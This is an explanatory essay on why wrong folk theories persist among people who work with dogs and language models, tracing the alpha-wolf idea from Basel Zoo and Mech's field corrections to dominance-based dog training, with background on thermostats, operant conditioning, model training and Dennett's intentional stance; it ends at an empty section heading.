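# How wrong folk theories of dogs and language models persist among the people who work with them

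## Folk theories of trained minds, and what it means for one to be wrong

A folk theory is an informal explanation of how a system works. People build it from experience and hearsay, and they use it to decide how to act on the system. They have folk theories about home heating, moving objects and the feeds on their phones, as well as about dogs and language models, the programs behind chatbots.

Dogs and language models are both trained systems. Feedback has shaped their behaviour, and the people who direct them cannot look inside to see what it changed. These practitioners include dog trainers, software developers and anyone who spends much of the day writing instructions to a chatbot. Some of their theories are wrong, and a few have persisted after being refuted. For instance, dog trainers took the idea of the "alpha" wolf from zoology, and some kept it after zoologists had corrected it.

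### Where the idea comes from

Anthropologists and cognitive scientists used the term "folk theory" before anyone applied it to software. Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed Michigan residents about their thermostats and gave a definition that is still useful. The theories are "folk" because a social group shares them and its members learn them from everyday experience or from one another. They are "theories" because they use abstractions that apply to similar situations, allow predictions and guide behaviour. Kempton contrasted them with institutionalised theories, which specialists learn from scientific literature or controlled experiments.

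Researchers who study how people use computers took up the idea when social-media companies began to sort users' feeds with undisclosed algorithms. For *First I "like" it, then I hide it* (2016), researchers interviewed 40 Facebook users and counted ten folk theories of how the site chose what to show them. French and Hancock (2017), in *What's the Folk Theory?*, collected metaphors for the Facebook and Twitter feeds from 3,375 people. DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, in *How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (2018), had 28 young users arrange cards to show what they thought decided who saw their posts. The participants had drawn their theories from several sources, on and off the platform, and varied a good deal in how readily they changed them. DeVito and colleagues also consider a folk theory "good enough" for its holder if it helps that person reach a goal, whether or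 not it is correct.

*Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) reports two main theories of the recommendation algorithm among Spotify listeners. Some listeners thought it was a social being that watched them, while others thought it was a machine they could train.

Lin (2026), in *Six misconceptions about large language models*, argues that "folk" describes the kind of explanation, not the sophistication of the person giving it, so even a researcher can hold both a technical account and a folk theory of the same system. People may also hold several folk theories at once. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026) suggests that social-media users do this because they are unsure, and that after an event they pick whichever theory fits. A person who does this will rarely see a result that counts against their beliefs.

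### Three claims inside "it works"

A practitioner who says that something works may be claiming that the technique changes behaviour, that the theory behind it explains why, or that the theory correctly predicts untried cases. These claims need different evidence. Comparing behaviour with and without the technique can show that it causes a change, but not why, because rival explanations usually predict the same change. Telling them apart requires finding a case where they predict different results.

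A thermostat is a switch. The furnace runs at one rate, and the thermostat turns it off when the room reaches the set temperature. But Kempton found that many people think of the dial as a valve. One well-educated man in his thirties, whom Kempton calls Bill, compared it to a gas pedal because he thought that turning it further made the furnace put out more heat per minute.

Suppose someone with the valve theory turns the dial down every night to save fuel. This works, as the theory predicts, but the theory's explanation is wrong. The saving comes from the cooler house losing less heat through its shell, not from a valve closing. Now suppose the same person comes home to a cold house and turns the dial to 85°F to reach 68°F sooner. The valve theory predicts that this will work, but it doesn't, because the furnace produces heat no faster at the higher setting.

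Kempton notes that somebody coming in from the cold still feels chilly when the air reaches the right temperature, because clothes, walls and furniture warm up more slowly. Overshooting for a while can be more comfortable, so turning the thermostat up too high helps a little, though not because a thermostat works like a valve.

A better theory can still lead to a wrong conclusion. One woman told Kempton about her husband, who correctly understood the thermostat as a switch. He argued that turning it down and up again saved no fuel, because reheating the house and everything in it would use more than leaving the dial alone. He understood the device but knew too little about heat loss. Kempton thought that teaching everyone the switch theory might even waste energy, if people lost their reason for turning the heat down at night.

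Kempton estimated from a handful of small studies that between a quarter and a half of Americans used at least part of the valve theory. Three people reported that they had repeatedly tried and failed to talk a husband or wife out of it. Bill worked out the switch theory during his interview, to explain why his parents' furnace went on and off by itself at night, but seven months later he said that he had forgotten it and had probably gone back to his old habits. Kempton thought the persuaders failed because they were trying to correct a single belief when they needed to replace a whole theory, which already worked well for its owner and which nobody had acknowledged as a theory.

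### How people train a dog

Much of dog training relies on operant conditioning, or learning from the consequences of behaviour. A consequence that makes a behaviour more frequent is reinforcement, and one that makes it less frequent is punishment. "Positive" means that the trainer adds something and "negative" that the trainer takes something away, with no judgement implied. The examples below follow the definitions that *Improving dog training methods* (Vieira de Castro, Araújo and colleagues, 2021) sets out for a trial with police and military dogs.

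| | The trainer adds it | The trainer takes it away |
|---|---|---|
| **Something pleasant** | Positive reinforcement: a treat, praise or a game of tug follows the wanted behaviour, which becomes more frequent | Negative punishment: the dog misbehaves and loses its freedom for a while in a crate, and the behaviour becomes less frequent |
| **Something unpleasant** | Positive punishment: a jerk on the leash or a shout follows the unwanted behaviour, which becomes less frequent | Negative reinforcement: the pressure on the leash stops when the dog complies, and complying becomes more frequent |

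Methods in the bottom row are called aversive. Reward-based trainers use only the top row, while mixed-methods or "balanced" trainers use both. The table's terms go back to the psychologist B. F. Skinner in the 1930s, and dog trainers use them widely. *Working Dog Training for the Twenty-First Century* notes that some researchers would drop the distinction between positive and negative.

Strictly, whether something counts as reinforcement or punishment depends on its effect on the behaviour. If a dog barks at visitors, its owner shouts, and the dog barks more from then on, the shouting was reinforcement, whatever the owner intended. This is why the same Portuguese group wrote only of "intended" punishment and "intended" reinforcement when they coded videos of dog-school lessons for *Does training method matter?* (2020).

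None of these definitions mentions what the dog thinks. A trainer can use all four procedures competently and have no opinion on whether dogs feel guilt or ambition. People turn to a theory when they ask why the jerk on the leash worked. It may have worked simply because it was unpleasant or, as some trainers believe, because it showed the dog who was in charge. Both explanations predict that the dog will stop pulling, so seeing it stop doesn't help us choose between them.

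### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. In the first stage of training, as Lin describes it, developers run a very large body of text through the model and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its output, to raise the probability of the token that came next in the text. They minimise the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the correct token. −log *p* is zero when *p* is 1 and grows without limit as *p* approaches zero.

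Developers then train the model further on instructions paired with good responses, and on a reward signal derived from people's preferences between answers. Lin stresses that this later training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge, rather than putting a removable filter over a neutral core. As with the dog, feedback makes some behaviour more likely without showing what it changed inside.

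Unlike a dog trainer, a chatbot user trains nothing, because a model's weights stay fixed once it is in use. The prompt, the text someone gives the model to get a response, changes only what the model is responding to. The product usually adds more text that the user may not see, such as standing instructions from the company, earlier turns of the conversation, and documents it has looked up. A correction that seems to have taught the model something lasts only as long as it remains in that text or the product stores it and puts it back.

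Chance also affects every ordinary answer. The model supplies probabilities, and the software draws a token according to them, adds it to the text and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often the software draws something other than the most likely token. Suppose a model answers a certain question correctly 60% of the time. A user asks it, gets a wrong answer, rewords the prompt and gets a right one. Even if the rewording made no difference, this would happen about one time in four (0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24).

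Many models write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer, and chance can affect this reasoning as well as the wording of the answer. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked repeatedly for a probability from each line of reasoning. Roughly half of the variation in the answers to a single case came from which line of reasoning the model had written. Two runs of one model on the same question can thus reach different judgements, each supported by a coherent argument.

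### The intentional stance

Practitioners constantly say that the dog wants the ball or that the model thinks the file is missing. This is not necessarily a mistake. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the best-known defence of such talk, which relies only on how well it predicts behaviour.

*True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting what a system will do. The physical stance uses the system's material make-up and the laws of physics, as when a cook predicts what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Someone taking the design stance assumes that the system will work as designed, whatever it is made of, and so can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. The intentional stance treats the system as a rational agent. One works out what it ought to believe, given its situation, and what it ought to want, given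 its purpose, and then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. For example, one might predict that a chess program will not take a knight because it knows that it would then lose a rook.

Dennett holds that the success of such predictions is an objective matter, and he uses a thought experiment to answer the worry that they merely reflect our ignorance. Martians who could calculate the movement of every particle on Wall Street could predict exactly how a stockbroker's finger will move while ordering 500 shares of General Motors. But if they had no notion of an order, they would miss the pattern that descriptions in terms of belief and desire pick out, which is that countless other movements, by other people, would have had the same effect on the market.

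An obvious objection to the intentional stance is that it seems to fit everything. A lectern behaves just like an agent that believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there. Dennett replies that we already knew the lectern would do nothing and made up the beliefs to match. He thinks the stance is justified only where it yields predictions we did not already have. *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* adds that talk of beliefs should group together behaviour that no single mechanism unifies. An animal looks for food in many ways and in response to many signals, and nothing in its chemistry groups just those actions together. A thermostat does not meet this requirement, because describing its one switch is enough to explain what it does.

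Writers disagree about how much follows from successful prediction. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) presents the intentional stance as a practical strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature. Dennett went further, and held that any system whose behaviour the strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the full sense. But he distinguished having "a good strategy" from "knowing why it works", and did not think that prediction settles what goes on inside the system. One can accept the empirical claim that behaviour follows a pattern of beliefs and desires, and still doubt the separate empirical claim that a matching pattern in the machinery produces that behaviour.

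Smolin and Wilder tested the argument by giving language models 16 differently worded requests about each of 500 cases in three areas: whether to test a patient for kidney disease, who was the werewolf in a party game, and how a social-science experiment had come out. Some requests asked for a probability and others for a decision. If a model has something like a degree of belief about a case, a single number inferred from some of its answers should predict the rest. For highly capable models it did, ranking outcomes correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The predictions were much worse for weak models, which often changed their decisions when the researchers presented the same choice as a bet. The test covers yes-or-no questions and single decisions, and Smolin and Wilder warn against assuming that the models form beliefs by the mechanisms people use.

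We can therefore attribute beliefs and wants to dogs and models, but each attribution needs its own evidence. A model's consistent use of its estimate of kidney disease is not evidence that it wants money, and a dog's reliable interest in food is not evidence that it cares about rank.

Many owners believe that a dog's "guilty look" means it knows it has misbehaved, but this belief has failed such a test. If it were right, the look should appear more often after a misdeed. *Disambiguating the "guilty look"* (2009) tested this with 14 dogs, whose owners forbade them to eat a treat and then left the room. The trials varied whether the dogs had a chance to disobey and what the owners knew about it when they returned. Disobedience made no difference to the look, but scolding increased it, especially in dogs that had obeyed. The sample was small, and the result does not prove that dogs never react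 to what they have done. Still, an owner who scolds a dog and then sees the look will take it as a sign of guilt, even though the scolding produced it.

### What can persist

When people say that a wrong theory persists, they may mean the stated theory, the technique or the vocabulary, and any of these can persist without the others. Kempton's interviews contain nearly every combination. Bill believed that a high setting would warm the house faster, but he sometimes avoided using one because it struck him as sinful, and so behaved just like someone with the correct theory. He also denied having any theory, and called himself ignorant about thermostats within minutes of explaining in detail how they worked. A Michigan farmer had the correct theory but explained it in words used for people, saying that once the house is warm, "she'll kick off automatically".

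People can also adopt new words without adopting the theory behind them. Kempton reports that physics students reinterpret what they hear in class to fit the ideas about motion they already had, and compares this to contact between cultures, where people take up isolated terms and fit them into their older way of thinking. A dog trainer may stop saying "alpha" without changing anything else, or may keep saying it and mean no more by it than the farmer meant by "she". To find out, we have to ask trainers what they believe and watch what they do.

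## The alpha wolf in zoology, from Basel Zoo to Ellesmere Island

The idea of the alpha wolf comes from a study of zoo animals. Rudolf Schenkel, a zoologist at the University of Basel, began watching the wolves in the city's zoo in 1934 and published *Expression Studies on Wolves* in 1947. He was mainly interested in how wolves affect one another through posture, facial expression and scent. To interpret these signals, he first had to work out the wolves' social relationships.

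### The wolves at Basel Zoo

The zoo kept two packs, one after the other. Up to ten wolves shared an enclosure of about 10 by 20 metres. The wolves were of two types, one larger than the other, and Schenkel could not find out where they had come from.

Each winter the wolves became friendlier, and then violent rivalries broke out between animals of the same sex. These ended in separate rank orders for males and females. Schenkel called the wolf at the top of each order an "alpha" animal. The two alphas formed a pair, and each kept its place by constantly watching and suppressing rivals of its own sex. Schenkel judged a wolf's rank by its body language. A high-ranking male raised his tail and stared at other wolves, while a low-ranking one pulled his tail in, laid back his ears and looked away.

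The wolves fought less than the popular picture of an alpha suggests. Most quarrels ended without a real battle, and the few battles Schenkel saw were generally between contenders for the top position. The weakest animals suffered the worst violence. Several high-ranking wolves sometimes attacked one of them repeatedly over a long period, and could wound it fatally. The zoo had put two types of wolf together, and with a few exceptions the attackers were of the larger type and the victims of the smaller, so part of what Schenkel saw may have been hostility between the types.

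At least one later summary makes Schenkel's study sound more certain than it was. Myslajek (2015) calls its conclusions unequivocal, but Schenkel wrote that rank orders in wolf packs are "by no means definitive and clear cut" and that they shift with the season and with changes in the pack.

Schenkel also knew that captivity affected what he saw. He thought that in the wild the leading pair left the pack at the end of winter to raise their young, but the fence kept the captive pair from leaving. He noticed that rivalries became violent only when a group contained both sexes, and that small groups rarely quarrelled. He reasoned that conflict inside a group would be greatest when the wolves were numerous enough to feel safe and had no prey to hunt and no other pack to fight.

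He had no good account of wild wolves for comparison, because no thorough study of their social life existed. For a rough picture, he referred readers to the animal stories of Jack London and Ernest Thompson Seton. He believed that wolves gathered into packs at the start of each winter. In a footnote, he mentioned that a pack might instead generally be a pair of wolves with their yearling or two-year-old offspring, an idea he had found in Young and Goldman's *The Wolves of North America* (1944) and one that later fieldwork supported.

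### From the zoo to wild packs

The American biologist L. David Mech applied Schenkel's term to wild wolves in *The Wolves of Isle Royale* (National Park Service, 1966). In the winters of 1959 to 1961, he had watched a pack of 15 or 16 wolves from an aircraft over Isle Royale, an island in Lake Superior. Two wolves at the front held their tails high, and the others crouched as they passed. Mech recognised both postures from Schenkel's drawings and concluded that the two were probably the alpha pair. But he could not tell the wolves apart from the air, and he admitted that he did not know whether the wolf that led the hunts and woke the pack was the alpha male, or even the same wolf each time.

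According to the National Wildlife Federation's *Watching Wolves On a Wild Ride*, Isle Royale's first wolves crossed the ice from Canada in the winter of 1949 and were probably a single mated pair. If so, Mech's pack was probably an extended family. An observer in the air would see two parents with raised tails and their grown offspring crouching. The postures would look the same if the two leaders had fought their way to the top, so the observer could not tell from posture alone which explanation was right.

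Adolph Murie had the same difficulty in Alaska. In *The Wolves of Mount McKinley* (1944), he described a male he thought was unmated, though the other wolves approached it cowering, as if it were their "lord and master". In the International Wolf Center's *50 Years in Print, L. David Mech's The Wolf Remains Relevant* (2020), Mech pointed out that Murie had no way of knowing which wolf was the father. The description could easily fit a breeding male with his maturing young.

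Mech's next book made the alpha wolf famous. He wrote *The Wolf: Ecology and Behavior of an Endangered Species* in the late 1960s, when the last general account of wolves dated from 1944, and Doubleday published it in 1970. Schenkel's study was then the main work on wolf social behaviour, so Mech referred to it often. He told this story in *Whatever Happened to the Term "Alpha Wolf"?* (International Wolf Center, 2008). By then more than 120,000 copies of the book were in circulation, and most other general books on wolves had relied on it, which spread the mistake further.

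The book described the wild pack as usually a family. Mech later listed it among the publications that had done so, along with Murie's and Young and Goldman's. Zoologists had known about family packs since the 1940s but had not used that knowledge to question the idea of a ruler who wins the position by force.

Field researchers went on using the captive studies to interpret what they saw. Rolf Peterson, who watched Isle Royale's packs in the early 1970s, wrote in a 1977 monograph for the National Park Service that the basic structure of a pack was "well understood from studies of captive wolves". In his own careful observations, an alpha wolf, usually the female, was at the front of the travelling pack in 43 of 61 cases, and about 69% of the courtship he saw was between alphas. In the breeding season of 1972, he saw no open threats from the alpha male of one pack. That fits a family better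 than a contest, and the pack did seem to consist mainly of a pair and their sexually immature young.

### Thirteen summers on Ellesmere Island

Ellesmere Island is in the Canadian Arctic, so far from hunters that its wolves show little fear of people. In 1986 Mech got a pack there used to his presence, and he returned every summer until 1998. He and an assistant could recognise each wolf and sometimes watched from a metre away. Depending on the year, the pack consisted of a breeding pair and their pups, yearlings or two-year-olds. In 1990 and 1991 it also included an old female that no longer bred.

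In *Alpha Status, Dominance, and Division of Labor in Wolf Packs*, Mech (1999) reported which wolves submitted to which, based on postures that observers recorded. Usually the wolf showed "active submission", approaching excitedly with its ears lowered, wagging its tail and licking up at the other's mouth. In "passive submission", the wolf rolls onto its side or back and the dominant wolf sniffs its groin. The table totals Mech's counts.

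| Summer | Pack members besides the breeding pair | Submissions to the breeding male | To the breeding female | To other wolves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | Pups and two yearlings | 15 | 13 | 2 |
| 1990 and 1991 | Pups and the old female | 61 | 18 | 1 |
| 1993 | Three yearlings | 17 | 10 | 4 |
| 1994 | Pups and two two-year-olds | 25 | 9 | 8 |
| 1992, 1996 and 1998 | Pups in 1992 and 1996, none in 1998 | 34 | 0 | – |

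The breeding pair received 202 of the 217 submissions. All the other wolves, including his mate, deferred to the breeding male, and the young wolves and the old female also deferred to his mate. The male deferred to her only once, wagging his tail and body as he approached her in the den, where she was with young pups. While the pups were very small, she rushed to them whenever he or any other wolf came near.

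The counts probably include behaviour that had little to do with rank. Mech could not distinguish active submission from begging for food, and a male returning from a hunt often responded to the behaviour by regurgitating food. But begging does not explain the three times the breeding female passively submitted to the male, which Mech took as clear evidence that she was subordinate.

Her lower rank did not stop her from taking his food. Mech once threw the male a dead hare of about 5 kg while the female was equally far away on the other side. She rushed over, snatched it from his mouth and took it to the den, and he did not try to get it back. When Mech gave him a second hare, he ate the head and carried the rest half a kilometre to her. In 1998, when the pair had no pups, the female greeted the male submissively while holding a bone, then snapped at him and kept the bone from him for an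 hour.

Wolves of any rank tried to steal food, and every wolf defended what it had in its mouth. Six of the 13 attempts Mech listed succeeded, including one by a yearling male against the breeding male. At a large carcass such as an adult moose, wolves of all ranks eat at the same time. With smaller prey, such as a musk ox calf, the parents may eat first and decide when the others can. If food is scarce, they keep it from their older offspring and feed the pups, which rank below everyone. Mech concluded that the main practical benefit of dominance was being able to choose who got the food.

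Mech saw no contest for rank in any of the 13 summers. This is strong evidence against constant fighting, but it comes from one pack and only from summer, and at least one change of position happened when he wasn't there to see it. The old female was the breeding female in 1988 and 1989. By the summer of 1990, a younger female, a yearling in 1988, had replaced her, and the old female submitted to the younger one. Mech accepted that tension might rise in the winter breeding season, but argued that most packs have only one breeding pair, so their members have little to compete over.

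Mech also rejected the idea that some wolves are born to lead. In 1971, M. W. Fox had suggested that differences in emotional reactivity might reveal the future alpha in a litter of captive pups, and that timid, low-ranking wolves probably did not breed in the wild. Mech replied that captive wolves gain and lose alpha status, and that he knew of no mature captive wolf that failed to breed when its keepers paired it with a mate away from the group. He also knew of no wild wolf that left its parents' pack for good and lived long enough to breed but never did. A young wolf at the bottom of its parents' pack will probably lead its own pack if it survives.

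### Why strangers in a pen behave differently from a family

A wild pack usually begins when a young male and female leave their parents' packs, meet, and settle where there is prey and no other pack. They have pups, feed them and lead them around the territory. The pups follow their parents from the start, so the parents don't have to win a contest to lead them. The next year another litter arrives, and the yearlings are senior to the new pups as older children are to younger ones.

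Young wolves generally leave the pack before they could become serious rivals. Most leave at one or two years old, and few stay beyond three. Wild wolves are not known to breed before 22 months, and some do not mature until at least four years old. A typical pack therefore has a single breeding pair and several young wolves that will soon leave.

Zoos and researchers usually assembled captive packs from various sources, so the adults had no parent-child relationship to settle who deferred to whom. Several were sexually mature and competed for mates every winter. In the wild, a wolf that lost could leave to look for a mate elsewhere, but in an enclosure it had to stay near the winner, often for years. Mech thought that most species would form a hierarchy under these conditions, and compared using captive packs to understand wolf families to studying human families in refugee camps.

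The Basel wolves differed from the Ellesmere pack in kinship, space, diet and freedom to leave, so comparing the two cannot show how much each difference mattered. Large wild packs help a little, because some contain several breeding females without being confined. In an unpublished 1977 thesis, Haber reported intense rivalries in one such pack during the breeding season, which suggests that competition for mates can produce conflict even without confinement. Mech suspected that part of the difference came from how observers interpreted what they saw. In 1994 he sometimes saw a mother pin her two-year-old daughter hard to the ground. Another person might have called this hostile, but to him she looked like a parent dealing with a pup she could not control.

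### Where "alpha" may still fit

Mech accepted that some wolves dominate others. He thought "alpha" was probably appropriate for captive groups of unrelated adults, and in 1999 he also accepted it for the few large wild packs with several litters, where older breeders probably dominate younger ones. He objected to using it for an ordinary pack because any parent dominates its young offspring, so the label adds no information, and because it falsely implies a rigid hierarchy based on force.

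Packs with more than one breeding female or male are uncommon but well documented. David Ausband, a wolf researcher at the US Geological Survey and the University of Idaho, estimated in Scientific American's *Is the Alpha Wolf Idea a Myth?* (2023) that they made up perhaps 10 to 15% of packs in the northern Rocky Mountains before people resumed hunting and trapping wolves there in 2009. Since then he has found only one such pack in Idaho.

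These packs form where food is plentiful and leaving is dangerous. Yellowstone National Park has many elk and many wolves, and a young wolf that sets out alone risks being killed by a neighbouring pack, so some stay at home into adulthood. One Yellowstone pack, Druid Peak, reached 37 wolves in 2001. More than one female may breed in such a pack, and they may compete to do so. Ausband thinks that "alpha" applies here because one dominant female is still in charge. He adds that the second breeding female is usually her daughter, so the dominant female may still owe her position to having been the mother.

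In 2008 Mech accepted that "alpha" was not incorrect for these packs, but suggested "matriarch" or "dominant female" for the mother and "subordinates" for her breeding daughters. In *Wolf News and Information*, he now recommends "dominant breeder" and "subordinate breeder". For an ordinary pack, "breeding male" and "breeding female" or just "parents" will do. He and Ausband largely agree about how the wolves behave, but differ over whether "alpha", given its history, can describe that behavior without misleading people.

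Neither position supports the popular image of a single male in command. *Leadership in Wolf, Canis lupus, Packs*, Mech's follow-up paper of 2000, reports that the male on Ellesmere left the den first on 22 of 29 occasions. But *Leadership Behavior in Relation to Dominance*, a later study of wolves in winter, found that dominant males and females led about equally.

### How slowly the correction spread

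When Mech published his 1999 paper, most biologists and the public had adopted the alpha concept, and people often asked him what kind of fighting it took for a wolf to become an alpha. Some researchers changed their language within a few years. In 2003 Mech and Luigi Boitani edited *Wolves: Behavior, Ecology, and Conservation*, a 448-page book by 23 authors, which mentions "alpha" in only six places, each time to explain why the term is outdated. In 2008 a group of 19 wolf biologists published a long article about what happens to a pack when a breeder dies, and never used the word in it.

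In his 2008 article for the International Wolf Center, Mech wrote that some colleagues had accepted the change, some used the old term and then corrected themselves mid-conversation, and some seemed unaware of the issue. He cited a saying that new science takes about 20 years to gain general acceptance. The same issue of the magazine, which listed Mech as its technical editor, offered readers an "Alpha Wolf" membership for $1,000.

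In a 2020 interview with the International Wolf Center, Mech said he thought the term rarely appeared in peer-reviewed publications, though he gave no count. He said reporters, the public and writers of popular books still used it. He blamed himself for having publicised the idea in *The Wolf*. In 2021 wolf researchers were still explaining the mistake to the public. Barbara Zimmermann of Inland Norway University of Applied Sciences said in *Wolf packs don't actually have alpha males and alpha females* that the concept does not work for wild wolves.

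*The Wolf* stayed on sale without a correction. Mech had been too busy to revise it for the 1981 paperback and added only a three-page preface, mostly about where wolves lived and his latest fieldwork. After he changed his mind about alphas, he tried to have the book withdrawn. B12 Partners' *Alpha Male a Mistaken Trope* (2009) quotes a statement from his website that the book was still in print "despite my numerous pleas to the publisher". Two years later it came out as an e-book. It went out of print in 2022, 23 years after Mech's paper correcting it.

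## How pack rank entered dog training, and what studies of dogs found

Dominance theory is the trainers' doctrine that dogs misbehave to gain rank and that owners must outrank them. Trainers were teaching people to use force on dogs decades before Schenkel published anything about wolves, but popular histories usually trace the theory to his study of the wolves at Basel Zoo. Myslajek, for example, writes that trainers read Schenkel and then "enthusiastically based their instruction around a show of force".

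### Force before the alpha wolf

Konrad Most, who trained police dogs in Germany, published his manual in 1910. This was 37 years before Schenkel's paper. The manual came out in English as *Training Dogs* (Most, 1954). He used rewards, but also compulsion, with tools such as a switch and a spiked collar. He explained how to time rewards and punishments and how to teach a complicated task in stages, nearly thirty years before Skinner set out the principles of operant conditioning.

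William Koehler trained dogs for the American military and later for Walt Disney's studios. In *The Koehler Method of Dog Training* (1962), he mocked trainers who used treats, and he told owners to jerk the leash hard. He thought timid, nagging corrections were cruel because they upset the dog. To stop a dog from digging, he advised filling the hole with water and holding the dog's head under until the dog nearly drowned.

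Pat Miller, an American trainer who gave up such methods, wrote in Whole Dog Journal's *Kinder Than A Monk?* that Koehler portrayed dogs as "resentful, revengeful, deceitful, and deliberately defiant". This is a critic's summary, but the theory it describes is not about rank, since a dog could defy an order out of resentment without wanting to lead the household.

Blanche Saunders, who promoted obedience classes across the United States in the 1950s, taught her students to give a command, jerk the leash and then praise the dog. She explained that dogs connect what they do with a pleasing or displeasing result. This explanation is close to Skinner's and does not depend on pack rank. Others later defended the same leash jerk as a way to show leadership.

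### The Monks of New Skete and the alpha roll

The Monks of New Skete, an Orthodox Christian community in Cambridge, New York, breed and train German shepherds. Their first book, *How to Be Your Dog's Best Friend* (1978), seemed kind to readers who knew Koehler's. It urged owners to listen to their dogs and to care about the relationship as well as obedience. It also recommended shaking a dog by the scruff, hitting it under the chin, and forcing it onto its back and holding it there until it submits. The book called this last technique the "alpha-wolf rollover", and trainers now call it the alpha roll.

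The monks popularized the alpha roll but may not have invented it. In *Learn About the Myth of the Alpha Roll*, Whinery (2010) dates it to at least the 1960s but doesn't name an earlier text.

The monks' name for the technique refers to wolves, as does their chapter on discipline. In a passage quoted in a reader's Goodreads review, they ask whether training without force is "in harmony with the natural dynamics of pack existence", then discuss the wolf pack. Miller, who read the book in 1983 and used the alpha roll on her own puppy, remembered a different justification, that the owner was only copying how a mother dog disciplines her pups.

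In 1999 Miller still accepted that mother dogs do this, but objected that people cannot copy them subtly enough. By 2011 she had a stronger objection, writing in Whole Dog Journal's *Debunking the "Alpha Dog" Theory* that the monks had misread a posture that less assertive dogs adopt voluntarily. This agrees with Mech's description of passive submission, in which the wolf rolls itself over. Wolves do sometimes pin each other, as Mech saw a mother do to her grown daughter. The alpha roll therefore bears some resemblance to wolf behavior, but we cannot infer from this how a dog will respond when a person does it.

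Job Michael Evans, the monk who wrote most of the 1978 book, later left the monastery. The trainer Kaye Hargreaves recalled him telling a 1993 conference in Toronto that he no longer taught the scruff shake or the alpha roll because too many owners had been bitten. By Hargreaves's account, he wanted to revise the book but could not because the monks held the copyright. The monks' second book, *The Art of Raising a Puppy* (1991), recommended both techniques again. Brother Marc of New Skete defended the scruff shake in a 1999 interview with Miller and said that Koehler's books made a lot of sense.

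The monks withdrew the alpha roll in the revised edition of 2002. "We no longer recommend this technique and strongly discourage its use," they wrote, in a passage Whinery quotes. They warned that the owner might be bitten in the face, "particularly with a dominant dog", and that the conditions in which the roll might work were too risky for the average owner. They gave up the technique because it was dangerous, but still described dogs as dominant.

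They also kept the theory. *Divine Canine* (2007) recommended staring hard into a misbehaving dog's eyes to establish "the proper hierarchy of dominance between person and pet". Ten years later, Brother Christopher and the trainer Marc Goldberg published *Let Dogs Be Dogs*. The animal behaviourist Patricia McConnell reviewed it and found that almost every page mentioned the need for a pack leader. She also found instructions for snapping the leash when a dog failed to sit.

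McConnell once put "Leader of the Pack" in the title of a booklet she wrote to counter harsh methods like Koehler's. She later withdrew the booklet because the idea of a pack leader was outdated and people often misused it.

### Cesar Millan's pack leader

In 2004, five years after Mech's correction, the National Geographic Channel launched *Dog Whisperer with Cesar Millan*, in which Millan tried to reform problem dogs. Skeptoid, a podcast that examines popular myths, describes his approach as dominance and submission. Millan teaches on his website that dogs are pack animals with a leader and followers. Miller had thought that reward-based training was winning, and she blamed the programme for making alpha theory fashionable again. By 2011, she wrote, its followers used the theory to explain housetraining accidents and stealing food from the counter as well as aggression.

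Millan based one of his rules for owners on a claim about wolves. A trainer writing for Psychology Today (2010) remembered seeing him on a New York news programme in 1997, insisting that no dog walk ahead of him and giving the behaviour of wolves as the reason. Peterson's observations on Isle Royale had already shown that wolves do not follow this rule reliably.

A trainer can believe in pack rank without using force. The English trainer Jan Fennell also taught owners to act as the alpha, but she rejected physical domination and had them use consistent signals instead.

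### Did wolf research found the practice or justify it?

Critics who blame a flawed wolf study disagree about which one. Miller names Schenkel's, from the 1930s and 1940s. Whinery refers to a study from the 1950s, and Positively's *Pack Theory Debunked* cites research on captive wolves in the 1970s. Semyonova (2009), in *The 100 Silliest Things People Say About Dogs*, instead blames Konrad Lorenz, an Austrian who helped found the study of animal behaviour and wrote popular books about dogs. Semyonova also stresses Lorenz's links to Nazi science, which have no bearing on whether dogs form hierarchies.

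Trainers could have learned about alpha wolves without reading Schenkel. Zoologists published several more studies of captive wolves in the 1960s and 1970s, and Mech spread the idea to general readers in 1970, eight years before the monks' first book. This timing makes it plausible that the monks learned of wolf research secondhand or thirdhand, but does not prove it.

*Fulfilling Your Dog's Potential*, a scholarly article on how training has changed, associates methods based on human dominance with masculinity, particularly military masculinity. It treats the belief that dogs are pack animals in need of a leader as a way to justify those methods. The dates support this view for coercion in general, since Most was teaching it long before anyone had described an alpha wolf. The alpha roll may be an exception. The monks named it after wolves, and nobody has traced it to a time before Schenkel,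 so trainers may have derived the technique from an idea about wolves as well as using that idea to justify it.

### From wolves to dogs to people

Miller sums up the usual argument as follows. Dogs are descended from wolves, and an aggressive alpha male rules the wolf pack, so people need to dominate their dogs. To get from wolves to the family pet, the argument needs several further assumptions:

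1. Wolves keep order by fighting for rank. This describes some captive groups of unrelated adults. As Mech showed, a typical wild pack is a family led by the parents.

2. Dogs organise themselves as wolves do. Free-ranging dogs mostly scavenge, while wolves hunt large prey together. Most adult dogs in a group try to breed, whereas a wolf pack usually has one breeding pair. Wolf parents also get help from their grown offspring in feeding the pups, while a mother dog generally raises hers alone. Dogs still use many of the wolf's postures, but these may have changed their meaning during domestication.

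3. Pet dogs compete as free-ranging dogs do. Owners provide a pet's food and protection and usually decide whether it breeds, so it has much less to compete for.

4. Dogs include people in their rank order and want to rise above them. This is a claim about what dogs want from another species, and no observation of wolves or dogs among themselves can establish it.

5. Force is how an owner gains rank. Even where one animal regularly defers to another, it often does so without being attacked. On Ellesmere Island, young wolves approached their parents and submitted of their own accord.

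In *Dog Behavior and Training*, the veterinary behaviourists Horwitz and Landsberg ask how the theory can be true of dogs if it is no longer considered true of wolves. The zoologists' correction removed one reason for believing that dogs compete for rank, but dogs might do so even if wolves do not, so researchers had to watch dogs to find out.

### Pairs without a hierarchy

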